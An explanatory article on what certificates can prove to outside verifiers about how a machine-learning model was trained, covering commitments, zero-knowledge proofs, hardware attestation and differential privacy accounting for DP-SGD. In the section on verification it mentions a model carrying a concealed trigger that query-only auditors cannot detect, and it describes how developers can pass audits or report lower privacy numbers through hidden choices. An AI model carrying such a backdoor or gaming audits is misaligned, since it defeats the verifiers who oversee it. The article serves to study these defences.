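# What formal guarantees about a model's training can certify to outside verifiers

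## What does it take to convince an outsider about how a model was trained?

Training leaves few readable traces in a machine-learning model, so someone who receives the finished model, or only its answers, can seldom tell which data or procedure its makers used. The *developer*, the party that trained the model, can offer a *certificate* to support a claim about the training. A certificate is any object that an outsider can examine as evidence for the claim, such as a mathematical proof, a checkable log or a signed report from a chip. The *verifier* is the regulator, auditor or member of the public who has to decide whether to believe the claim.

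*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance company that uses a model to approve or deny claims. An auditor wants to know whether the model decides accurately, but the company will not share the model because of privacy and competition concerns.

The US National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC, 2026) has drafted a questionnaire for insurers about their AI models, which twelve states began to try out in March 2026. In one part, insurers report each high-risk model's version number, how they validated it and when they last tested it. In another, they report how the model uses some two dozen types of data, from crime statistics to voice analysis, and who supplied them. The answers are the insurer's own account, though examiners can ask for supporting documents. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI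 Governance* points out that the questionnaire is neither a certification programme nor a new law. Connecticut, one of the pilot states, has since proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 2026).

### From claims files to weights

Suppose the insurer has a million past claims, each with the decision that its experts consider right. The model is a formula with a large number of adjustable values, the *weights*, which start out random. The training program takes a *batch* of, say, 250 claims, applies the current formula to them and measures the error. It then computes the *gradient*, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the error, and moves each weight a little the other way. If θ stands for the weights, g for the batch's gradient and η for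 the step size, one step is

θ_new = θ_old − η · g

One pass through the million claims takes 4,000 such steps, and a run may make many passes. The insurer chooses the step size, the batch size and the number of passes beforehand. Such settings are called *hyperparameters*. A *random seed*, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, determines the initial weights and the order in which the claims are used.

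Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, treat each training step as a function that takes the old weights, a batch of data and any running totals the method keeps, and returns new weights and totals. A training run is a long sequence of these steps, and a dishonest developer could tamper with any of them, for instance by adding a batch of undeclared data or editing the weights directly. Tree-based models, which suit tables of claims, grow by different rules, but a fixed procedure still turns a dataset D into a model M, so M = Train(D).

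The insurer might make four kinds of claim. The first is about the *process*: that the insurer ran a given algorithm with given settings. The second is about the *data*, such as that the run used particular files or left others out. The third is about the finished *model*, such as that its error rate is below 5% on a particular test set. The fourth is about later *behaviour*, meaning how the model will treat next year's insurance claims, and the regulator will probably care most about this.

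Each claim about a model's training needs its own evidence, because one can be true when another is false. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, divided a model's life into stages, from raw data through training and evaluation to daily use. They found cryptographic tools for many single stages but no working system that joined them from end to end. An insurer can run exactly the training algorithm it declared on insurance claims that its staff mislabelled for years, and still get a bad model. Differential privacy bounds how much adding or removing one unit of data can change the probability of any training outcome. It is a property of the random training procedure, so nobody can verify it from the finished weights alone.

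### Fixing the data without showing them

The insurer can commit to the contents of its files in advance with a *hash function*, a public calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits. Changing one digit in one claim produces a very different string, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

With a million claims, it helps to arrange the hashes in a *Merkle tree*. The insurer hashes every claim separately, then hashes the results in pairs, then pairs of those, until one string remains, called the root. Anyone who holds the root can later check that a particular claim belonged to the set. The insurer shows the regulator that claim and the neighbouring hash at each level, about twenty hashes in all. The regulator recomputes the root from these and checks that it matches, without seeing the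 other 999,999 claims.

A bare hash can reveal its content when that content is easy to guess. If the insurer hashed only the number of passes in its training run, the regulator could hash 1, 2, 3 and so on until one matched. A *commitment* prevents this by mixing in a secret random number. It has to be *hiding*, so that the published value reveals nothing about the content, and *binding*, so that the insurer cannot later pass off different content as what it committed to.

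In a toy version, the insurer commits to a number m between 0 and 10 by picking a secret random r, also between 0 and 10, and publishing the remainder when 2^m × 3^r is divided by 23. If m is 5 and r is 7, then 32 × 2,187 = 69,984, which leaves a remainder of 18, so the insurer publishes 18. To open the commitment, the insurer reveals 5 and 7, and the regulator repeats the calculation. Until then, the regulator can't learn anything about m from 18, because for every m from 0 to 10 exactly one r gives 18.

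With numbers this small, the commitment isn't binding. The insurer could find in a minute that the pair m = 6, r = 0 also gives 18, and claim it had committed to 6 all along. Real schemes use a divisor hundreds of digits long and two bases whose relation nobody knows. With these, no known method can find a second pair in reasonable time on today's computers.

### Proof and attestation

Opening the commitment would expose the claims files, but a *zero-knowledge proof* lets the insurer show that a statement about the committed data is true without opening it. To see how this is possible, suppose a colour-blind inspector holds two balls that look identical to her, and the insurer's representative says that they differ in colour. She puts them behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. She repeats this twenty times. If the balls differ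 in colour, he can answer correctly every time. If they are the same colour, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince her that the colours differ, but she doesn't learn which colour either ball is.

The game has the three properties that Balan and colleagues list. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. *Soundness* means that a dishonest prover can get a false statement accepted only with negligible or bounded probability. *Zero knowledge* means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

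*ZKBoost* (2026) defines exactly what must be proved about training with XGBoost, a popular tree-based method. The claim is that the prover knows a dataset D and a model M, both hidden in commitments, such that M = Train(D). Proving only that such values exist would not be enough. In the toy commitment, 18 can be opened to any number, so the existence of an opening to 5 is no evidence that the insurer committed to 5. Cryptographers therefore require *knowledge soundness*, which means that a prover who convinces the verifier must hold the hidden values.

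Some proofs are short and require no back-and-forth between the developer and the verifier. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) stresses that users can check such proofs without matching the developer's computing power. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system in which the developer first commits to data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors ask questions about both later, and need not ask them all at once.

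An *attestation* is a signed statement that something is true, and it is only as trustworthy as its signer. The answers on the NAIC form are attestations by the insurer. A digital signature shows whose key signed a record and makes later tampering visible, but it does not show that the record is true. Sokolov (2026) argues in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that a correctly signed log can describe a different machine from the one that ran. He proposes that the hardware sign instead. A chip measures the programs that start on it and signs the result with a key that the operator cannot access, and an independent party compares the measurements with the expected ones. *PAL*M* (2026) extends the approach to properties of generative models. The regulator still has to trust someone, as Sokolov concedes, but relies less on the insurer and more on the chip's maker.

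Attestations can support some claims that proofs cannot. No proof can establish that a claims file describes a real car accident, but an adjuster who inspected the car can attest to it. Many certificates rely partly on proof and partly on trust. Liu and Sharma prove a limit on how often a false training record would pass, but their working system also contains a scrambled program that they assume the trainer cannot forge or alter. A proof of training usually exposes the model's architecture and the training procedure, which companies may regard as trade secrets, so Balan and colleagues suggest that regulators check such proofs privately and issue certificates, which everyone else would accept on the regulators' word.

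### Five checks

To trust any kind of certificate, an outsider needs to know exactly what it states and which assumptions the mathematics needs. The outsider also needs evidence that the developer ran the stated computation, that the inputs were what the statement assumes, and that the model in use is the certified one.

All five questions are easier to answer for a fully open model, whose developer publishes its data, code, settings and weights. Liu and Sharma contrast such models with open-weight models, where the training data and procedure stay hidden, and with models that outsiders can only query. The insurer's model is of the last kind. Some auditors get to see training data under a special arrangement, but *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) addresses the harder case where the verifier has no data and no reason to trust the developer.

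The wording of the statement deserves suspicion because a proof covers only the exact statement proved. If the insurer proves an error rate below 5% on the regulator's test set, the proof covers only that test set. The regulator wants something closer to a guarantee that the model would very likely pass on a fresh set drawn from the whole population of claims. Luck and colleagues show that the proof does not imply this. A regulator that finds the statement too narrow can run a wider test if the model is open, but if the model is confidential, it gets only the statements that the insurer is willing to prove.

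The word "proof" can obscure the assumptions a system relies on. Strictly, a proof is sound even against a cheat with unlimited computing power. Many practical systems are only *arguments*, which are sound as long as certain problems remain too hard for the developer's computers to solve. Some also need a trusted party to generate public starting values honestly. Confidentiality adds further assumptions. Luck and colleagues note that the verifier of an open model can do without commitments to the weights and use a proof system that hides nothing. The insurer needs both commitments and a proof system that keeps information hidden, and each depends on its own conditions.

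Anyone with enough hardware can repeat an open training run to check that it took place as described. Processors round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and an exact match requires the same numerical set-up. For a confidential run, the verifier lacks what is needed to repeat the training, and more testing of the finished model does not make up for this. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes a model with a concealed trigger that no auditor limited to queries could feasibly detect. Since queries alone may not reveal how a model was trained, the training itself has to be verified. A published hash identifies the weights but does not show how they were produced, a distinction that *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) traces to earlier work on training records.

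Even a flawless computation can mislead if its inputs are bad. A commitment binds the insurer to a set of files but doesn't ensure that they are genuine, complete or representative. Luck and colleagues found that a developer who sees the test set before committing can choose training data so that honest training produces a model that passes the audit but fails on fresh cases. Such an audit assumes that the test data are independent of the model and its training data. A fresh test set, unknown to the developer until after the commitment, restores that independence. If the files were public, outsiders could read them and notice duplicates or odd labels, but a commitment keeps them hidden. Balan and colleagues reported that existing pipelines did not fully verify the preparation of training data, where many such faults could enter.

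The insurer could also pass the audit with one set of weights and decide claims with another. The standard safeguard is to publish the commitment from the audit and attach to each decision a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) works through the same problem for a bank-like institution whose credit scores must come from the approved model. A switch need not be deliberate. At the August 2026 meeting of the NAIC working group, Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best warned that a vendor's update can change how a system behaves even if the insurer changes nothing. Publishing the weights helps least with this problem, because although anyone can hash them and compare them with the certified ones, a customer still cannot see which weights decided her claim while the insurer runs the model on its own servers.

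## What does a differential privacy guarantee promise?

Suppose the insurer tells the regulator that it trained its claims model with differential privacy, at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) describe differential privacy as a data holder's promise to each person in the data that allowing their data to be used in an analysis will not affect them, whatever other information anyone has. The two numbers measure how closely the insurer keeps that promise.

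A differential privacy guarantee covers only the effects of a person's own participation. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would have risen whether or not she took part, so the rise doesn't count as a breach of her privacy.

### The definition

Let A be the random training procedure, D and D′ any two datasets that differ by one unit of data, and S any set of possible outcomes, here finished weights. Under the definition in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008), A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

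Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one unit of training data can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus δ. At ε = 2 the factor is about 7.4. The probabilities come from random choices made during training, so a procedure with no randomness can meet the condition only by ignoring the data.

*Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, a post by the blogger Ted, illustrates the guarantee with a survey technique from the 1960s. A surveyor asks people whether they used illegal drugs last week, and each respondent secretly flips a coin. On heads they tell the truth, and on tails they flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. A drug user therefore says yes 75% of the time and a non-user 25% of the time. Either answer is at most three times as likely from one as from the other, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about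 1.1, and δ is zero. A yes proves little about one person, but the surveyor can still estimate the total. If 400 of 1,000 people say yes, about 250 of those answers come from the second coin flip. The other 150 come from the roughly 500 people who were told to answer truthfully, which suggests that about 30% of people used drugs.

The δ allows for rare outcomes that break the e^ε limit. If the insurer picked one of its million claims at random and published it in full, it would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = one in a million, because each claim has only that chance of appearing. δ should therefore be well below one divided by the number of records.

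### What an observer can learn

Imagine an observer who knows every claim in the insurer's dataset except Mary's and wants to find out whether hers is there too. If δ is negligible, seeing the weights can multiply the observer's odds by at most e^ε:

odds after ≤ e^ε × odds before

An observer who starts at even odds can reach at most 7.4 to 1, or 88% certainty, when ε = 2. When ε = 8, the limit is 2,981 to 1, or 99.97%. The table gives the highest certainty the observer can reach from different starting points.

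| Certainty before | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 99.3% | 99.97% |

These are ceilings for the worst possible dataset and the best possible observer, and a real attacker may get nowhere near them.

The same limit applies to membership inference, which uses statistical tests to guess whether a record was in the training data. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, explains that no such test can have both few false alarms and few misses. At ε = 2, a test that flags 1% of non-members can flag at most about 7.4% of members. At ε = 8, the bound would let it flag nearly all members.

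Unlike the binding property of the insurer's commitments, these limits hold even against observers with unlimited computing power, as Dwork and Roth note. They also cover anything anyone later computes from the weights without using the data again.

### How DP-SGD earns the number

Many procedures can satisfy the definition. For neural networks the standard one is DP-SGD, which comes from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). It modifies the ordinary training step, and Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, writes the result in essentially this form:

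θ_new = θ_old − η · ( Σ clip(g_d, L) + noise )

The program first draws a random batch. In the version easiest to analyse, each record enters the batch independently with a small fixed probability, so an observer can't tell which records a given step used.

It then computes a separate gradient g_d for every record d in the batch and *clips* it, shrinking any gradient longer than a limit L to length L without changing its direction. With L = 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Mary's claim can now shift the sum by at most L, no matter how unusual the claim is.

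Next the program adds a random number to each coordinate of the sum, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σL. The *noise multiplier* σ determines how well the noise hides a shift of size L. The noise doesn't grow with the batch, so it is smaller relative to the sum when batches are larger. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) therefore advises training a much smaller model with much larger batches than one would without privacy.

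Each step still leaks a little, and the developer has to add up the leakage. The simplest rule is addition, so two analyses with ε = 1 each have ε = 2 together. Over thousands of steps, this rule greatly overstates the leakage, and better mathematics gives a lower total for the same training. In one example with 400 passes through the data, *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* reports ε = 24.22 using an earlier method and ε = 2.55 using its own.

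Ganesh's totals assume that the observer sees the weights after every training step, although developers usually release only the final weights. He conjectures that hiding the earlier weights would improve the guarantee little, if at all, for general neural networks.

### One unit of what?

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, and called it the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. According to Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), training took 100,000 steps, with batches of about 518,000 text sequences and a noise multiplier of about 0.61. The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), with ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

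That sequence is the *unit of privacy*, and changing the unit changes who gets protection. OpenDP's *The Local Model* considers a dataset of taxi trips. If the unit is a person, an observer can't learn whether someone took any taxis. If the unit is a single trip, the observer can't detect that trip but may learn roughly how many the person took. If the unit is a user account, someone who opens a new account for every ride gets little more than trip-level protection.

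The unit of VaultGemma's privacy guarantee is a training sequence, which matches neither a person nor a document. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short documents together into one. It also sampled some documents up to seven times, and each repeated sequence counts as a separate unit under the guarantee.

Sinha and McKenna explain informally that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, VaultGemma essentially does not know it, and its answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never saw the sequence. "Similar" is a loose term here, since ε = 2 allows an answer to become 7.4 times as likely. If many sequences contain the fact, the model can generally supply it. That is desirable when the fact is the capital of France, but not when it is a person's illness that was discussed in a dozen forum posts.

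*Group privacy* puts numbers on this. By a standard lemma that Ganesh cites, an (ε, δ) guarantee for one unit implies a guarantee for any k units with

ε_k = kε and δ_k = k · e^(kε) · δ

For a person whose information appears in ten of VaultGemma's sequences, the group privacy lemma gives an ε of 20 and a δ of about 0.53, which leaves almost nothing of the guarantee. The lemma covers every possible procedure, so its bound is looser than necessary for DP-SGD. Ganesh calculated the exact values for a common image-classification set-up and found that, with δ held fixed, ε grew almost in proportion to the size of the group. If the same is true of VaultGemma, ε for ten sequences is a little over 20 at the original δ. But even an ε of 20 allows an observer's odds to rise by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million, which is enough to turn a one-in-a-million suspicion into 99.8% certainty.

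VaultGemma's δ is about one in nine billion, and its dataset has 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 13 billion sequences. The stated ε and δ alone would therefore not rule out a procedure that published one sequence at random, although DP-SGD does not do this. The same run also satisfies the definition with a smaller δ and a somewhat larger ε, and a verifier could ask for those values as well.

Google also tested whether the model copied its training text. It gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether the model continued with the next 50. The team detected no exact or approximate copying, whereas every earlier Gemma model copied some text. This is somewhat reassuring for people whose text appears repeatedly in the training data, but this test can't detect a fact that the model expresses in other words.

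Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that protecting each user's whole contribution would be better where data map clearly to users. Web text seldom maps clearly to users, but each of the insurer's claims carries a policy number, so the regulator can reasonably ask for a guarantee per policyholder instead of per claim.

### Outside the bound

A developer can get a small ε while losing much less accuracy by applying differential privacy only to the last stage of training. Developers usually *pretrain* a model on a huge collection of web data without any protection, then *fine-tune* it on a smaller sensitive dataset with DP-SGD. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) report in *Position* that the best private model trained from scratch reached about 39% accuracy at ε = 8 on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. A model pretrained on four billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1.

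They object to calling such a model private. In their hypothetical example, a company fine-tunes the language model GPT-2 on its users' messages with ε = 0.1, a very strong privacy guarantee. A man called Peter W. types in his name, and the model outputs his phone number, address and email. The company replies that it kept its promise, because the number came from the pretraining data. Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 can reproduce his number, which he had once included in a report to the government.

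Tramèr and colleagues respond to the objection that the leak happened when the number went online by arguing that a model spreads such details far beyond their original context. They also respond to the suggestion that the public needs to learn what the guarantee covers, arguing that people struggle to understand differential privacy even without two tiers of data. They suggest pretraining on curated text or on data whose owners agreed to this use. A verifier should ask which stages of training the reported ε covers.

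VaultGemma avoids this problem because Google applied DP-SGD throughout pretraining, but the guarantee covers only that stage. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* product page advertises the model as a base for custom models that are "private by design". If a hospital fine-tunes VaultGemma on patient records without differential privacy, Google's ε still applies to the web text but not to those records.

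The bound also doesn't measure a model's quality. A procedure that ignores its data and always outputs the same weights has ε = 0, and those weights could be useless, bigoted or dangerous. In practice, the noise reduces performance. VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, against 40% for a Gemma model of the same size without differential privacy. Sinha and McKenna judge VaultGemma to be about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

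A privately trained model may also state falsehoods rather than say nothing. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products that could not have been in its earlier training data. They then had it write articles on the same subjects and checked each claim against the originals. The originals supported 37.7% of the claims after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after private fine-tuning at ε = 8, slightly below the figure for a model that had not been fine-tuned. Facts had to appear several times in the data before a private model learned them.

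The noise hurts small groups most, since it can easily hide a pattern that few records share. Near, Darais and colleagues wrote the *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) for NIST, the US standards agency. In a talk about the guidelines, Near and colleagues warned that the noise can create or amplify bias. If the insurer has only a few hundred claims from wheelchair users, a model with a strong ε may still make poor decisions about them, and the regulator needs separate tests to find out.

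### Is choosing ε the hard part?

Dwork called the choice of ε a social question, and researchers still disagree about how hard that choice is. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) says that the difficulty of picking a meaningful value has often held back adoption, and that most guidance consists of lists of values others have used. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, note that there is no standard approach. They propose first deciding how much an adversary may learn, then converting that limit into ε. In the simple setting of the table, a regulator might decide that an observer who starts with 10% confidence must not exceed 50%. The observer's odds may then rise at most ninefold, which gives an ε of about 2.2.

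Cyffers thinks the critics are wrong to focus on the value of ε. She argues that privacy risk is hard to judge by any method, and that complaints about ε drive developers towards alternatives that guarantee nothing. She thinks only the order of magnitude of ε is important, and that what counts as a neighbouring dataset or an output deserves more scrutiny than the exact value. One of her examples is federated learning, in which many people train a model together while their data stay on their own devices. With 100 participants, the same algorithm with the same noise can give a guarantee of ε = 10 against the central server and about ε = 1 against outsiders who see only the combined result. A doctoral thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, similarly recommends choosing a sensible default over searching for the perfect value.

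Researchers also disagree about whether a large ε still means anything. Tramèr and colleagues call ε = 8 fairly weak. Cyffers replies that intuitions from yes-or-no questions mislead when there are many possible answers. In the coin-flip survey, people give their true answer 75% of the time at ε = 1.1. If they choose among 3,790 emoji instead, the same 75% corresponds to an ε of about 9.3. Her example can also support the other side, because the larger ε reflects a much larger gain in knowledge. If every emoji is equally likely beforehand, seeing the response raises an observer's certainty about the true answer from 0.03% to 75%.

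The disagreement shrinks once we specify what the observer is trying to learn. At ε = 8 the bound is almost worthless for membership, which an observer may already half suspect. But if a single record contains a random six-digit code, a blind guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, and access to the model raises that to at most about 0.3%. Even a large ε therefore provides real protection for secrets that are hard to guess and appear only once. Attacks on models trained with a large ε often succeed less than the bound allows, and Cyffers wants theory to explain why. Until it does, that extra safety is an experimental finding about particular attacks, and the certificate doesn't include it.

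### Weights or answers

DP-SGD protects the people whose data trained a model, even from an observer who holds the weights. That suits VaultGemma, whose weights anyone can download. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) argues that DP-SGD is a poor fit for companies that keep their weights private and sell only answers, because the noise it adds during training defends against access that nobody outside the company has.

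The alternative, *private prediction*, protects the answers instead. In most versions, the model is trained normally and the service adds noise to each response. Each token counts as a response and uses some of the privacy budget, so a page of text draws on the budget hundreds of times. With a fixed budget, the existing system PMixED must rely increasingly on a public model as the amount of text grows, and it loses most of what it learned from the private data.

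Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani try to avoid this by adding noise only where it is needed. They divide the private data into 128 overlapping subsets, with each record in exactly half of them, and train one version of the model on each subset. One version, chosen in secret, is the real one. All 128 vote on each token, and when they agree, the answer reveals nothing about which is real and needs no noise. After a million tokens, an observer guessing whether a given record was in the real version's data would be right at most 51.08% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Their guarantee is not differential privacy, because it relies on an assumed random choice among the subsets, whereas a differential privacy guarantee must hold for every possible dataset.

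The experiment also showed that hiding whether a phrase was in the training data does not necessarily keep the phrase itself secret, which matters if the phrase is a password. The researchers made the model memorise a planted phrase. An observer could not tell whether the real version of the model had trained on the phrase, but the model produced it at essentially the same rate either way.

Protecting the weights has a practical advantage for an outside verifier, because the developer uses the privacy budget only once, during training, and can then answer any number of questions. With private prediction, the verifier would also need evidence that the live service adds the right noise to every answer and stays within its privacy budget. The insurer in our example might well prefer private prediction because it shows customers only its decisions. But if it later sold the model, or a thief copied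 the weights, a guarantee that covered only the answers would no longer protect its policyholders.

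## Which hidden choices change the reported privacy number?

An accounting program usually calculates the ε in a privacy report from the noise multiplier, batch size, number of steps and δ that the insurer enters. The calculation relies on assumptions about how the training code forms batches, which datasets count as neighbours and what an observer can see, and the program cannot check them. Two insurers can therefore both report ε = 2 in good faith while one gives its policyholders far less protection than the other.

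### Forming the batches

Standard accounting assumes that records enter each batch independently at random, known as *Poisson subsampling*. Most training software instead shuffles the records and splits them into equal batches, because fetching random records from a dataset too big for memory is slow and training hardware works best with fixed-size batches. "Deep Learning with Differential Privacy", the 2016 paper that introduced DP-SGD, reports shuffling in practice but assuming independent draws to make the analysis easier. Many developers still shuffle records but calculate ε as if they were drawn independently.

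*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) reduces DP-SGD to the series of noisy batch sums that determines its privacy, then compares the ε that each way of forming batches can guarantee. In one setting, training makes a single pass over the data in 10,000 steps, with a noise multiplier of 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Poisson subsampling gives an ε below 1.96. Shuffling gives an ε above 10.99, which is hardly better than leaving the records in a fixed order (10.997).

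Their formulas let us work out the gap by hand. We measure everything in units of the clipping limit, so one claim can shift a batch's sum by at most 1. In the worst case, Mary's claim pushes the sum up by 1 and every other claim pushes it down by 1. An observer who knows this wants to find out whether the data contains her claim or a blank record in its place.

With shuffling, every batch has the same number of records, so the batch that holds Mary's claim or the blank has one fewer claim lowering its sum. Its sum is 2 higher than the others if it holds her claim and 1 higher if it holds the blank. The other claims thus help the observer find that batch. With Poisson subsampling, whether Mary's claim enters a batch does not depend on the other claims in it, so the observer has to search all 10,000 sums for an unexplained extra 1, and noise in any of them can cause a false alarm.

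Suppose the observer raises an alarm when any sum is unusually high. Rearranging the definition of differential privacy gives

e^ε ≥ (Pr[alarm with Mary's claim] − δ) / Pr[alarm without it]

| | Shuffling | Poisson subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| Excess that triggers an alarm | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Chance of an alarm with Mary's claim | 3.4 in a million | 3.8 in a million |
| Chance of an alarm without it | 0.00004 in a million | 0.4 in a million |
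| e^ε is at least | 60,000 | 7 |
| ε is at least | 11.0 | 1.9 |

An observer who starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that Mary's claim is in the data could become at most about 7% sure after the Poisson run, while the bound for the shuffled run allows 99.8%. More noise lowers both numbers, but the one for shuffling stays higher. At a noise multiplier of 1.3, ε is below 0.031 with Poisson subsampling and above 0.26 with shuffling.

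*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the worst case matters, given that real insurance claims don't all push against Mary's. It used audits, which measure how well an observer can tell runs with a test record from runs without it and convert the result into a lower limit on ε. The audits covered 101 combinations of settings from De and colleagues' work on image classifiers and Li and colleagues' work on language models. In two thirds of them, shuffling leaked substantially more than Poisson accounting allows. The largest gap was for a language model whose calculated ε was 3.0, while the audit measured a lower limit of 12.7.

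Those audits gave the observer control over the gradient of every record. The team also audited real neural networks with weaker observers. When the observer could insert one extra gradient per batch, a small image classifier with a calculated ε of 1.0 had a measured ε of 3.46 with batches of 100 images and 0.96 with batches of 1,000. When the observer could insert only the test record's gradient, the measured ε never exceeded the calculated one. People whose records are among ordinary data may therefore lose little privacy when a developer shuffles. But a differential privacy guarantee must hold in the worst case, and a developer who shuffles but reports the ε calculated for Poisson sampling hasn't proved that ε.

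Some programs only partly shuffle the data, either by shuffling records within a small buffer or by forming the batches first and then shuffling their order. When the calculated ε was 0.1, Annamalai and colleagues measured 0.29 for the first method and 1.00 for the second. They found the batch-first order in 290 public code files for non-private training, compared with about 10,800 files that shuffle first. Programmers could easily carry the batch-first order over into private training by mistake.

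The assumption that fails here is independent sampling, and developers can restore it. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) spreads the sampling across many machines and sets a maximum batch size well above the average. The program adds dummy records of zero weight to random batches that are too small and drops some records from those that are too large. A small correction to the accounting covers the dropped records. At the same noise level, the models performed about as well as models trained with shuffling, so developers of large models have little reason to report a privacy number that doesn't match their code.

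### One run, several correct numbers

Even when the assumptions match the code, the same run can have several valid values of ε, partly because accounting methods differ. For the Poisson run above, Chua and colleagues obtained 1.96 with one accountant and 3.43 with another. The higher figure comes from *Rényi* accounting, which summarises each step's leakage as an average that gives extra weight to the most revealing outcomes. These averages add up over the steps, but converting the total to ε and δ loses some precision. The lower figure comes from tracking the whole *privacy loss distribution* (how often each possible degree of leakage occurs), which a computer can do almost exactly. Both figures are upper limits on the same leakage, so a developer who switches from the first accountant to the second can report an ε more than 40% lower without changing the training.

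The choice of δ can have a larger effect, because every run satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs. Take a single pass over the data in fixed order with a noise multiplier of 1. From a formula that Chua and colleagues use, the run satisfies all of these at once:

| ε | δ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 0.000047 |
| 5 | 0.0000006 |

The first line has the smallest ε, but its δ of 0.021 is large enough that a company could meet the guarantee while publishing a random 2% of its records in full. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) warns that people often misinterpret δ and that it has no simple non-technical meaning.

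Experts also disagree about what δ should be. Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 specialists in differential privacy for *We Need a Standard*. One suggested setting δ to 1/√n for n records, and another preferred 1/(n log n). For the insurer's million claims, the first rule gives 0.001 and the second about 0.00000007. The first value is hard to defend because δ should be well below one in a million for a dataset of that size.

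The definition of neighbouring datasets also varies between reports. Under the *add/remove* definition, the datasets are identical except that one has an extra record. Under *substitution*, both have the same number of records and one record differs. For Mary, add/remove limits what an observer can learn about whether she filed a claim, while substitution limits what the observer can learn about which of two diagnoses her claim contains. Swapping a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so an add/remove guarantee of (ε, δ) implies only (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) for substitution. The insurer's ε of 2 could therefore become 4, which would raise the maximum increase in an observer's odds from a factor of 7.4 to 55.

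Shuffled batches complicate the comparison because removing a record changes the size of the dataset, which may then no longer divide evenly into batches. Researchers therefore often use a *zero-out* definition, which replaces the real record with a blank one that contributes nothing to the gradient, as in Mary's example. For Poisson subsampling, this gives the same ε as add/remove. An ε of 2 under substitution is usually a stronger guarantee than under either of the other definitions, and readers can't tell which definition applies unless the report names it.

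A developer might also claim a lower ε because it will release only the final weights, whereas standard accounting assumes that an observer sees the weights after every step. This is legitimate for some simple models whose error function is *convex*, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, because later steps can help hide what earlier ones revealed. Neural networks don't have this property. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Annamalai that, without extra assumptions such as convexity, hiding the earlier weights does not in general lower ε for DP-SGD with Poisson subsampling, which is in line with Ganesh's conjecture. If a developer claims a lower ε because the earlier weights are secret, the verifier should ask which assumption justifies it.

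### Trial runs

Before the final run, developers usually train many models with different step sizes, batch sizes and clipping limits, then keep the best. If they do this on the private data, the trial runs leak information too, even if nobody outside sees the discarded models.

Papernot and Steinke (2021) showed in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* that the choice of a hyperparameter can reveal who was in the training data. They trained a simple classifier on 40 artificial points and looked for the best value of its one hyperparameter. Adding eight outliers to the data changed the best value noticeably, so someone who learned which value the developer had chosen could infer whether the outliers were present. Papernot and Steinke therefore object to the common practice of tuning without privacy and then training the final model with it, because the final ε doesn't cover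 what the hyperparameters reveal.

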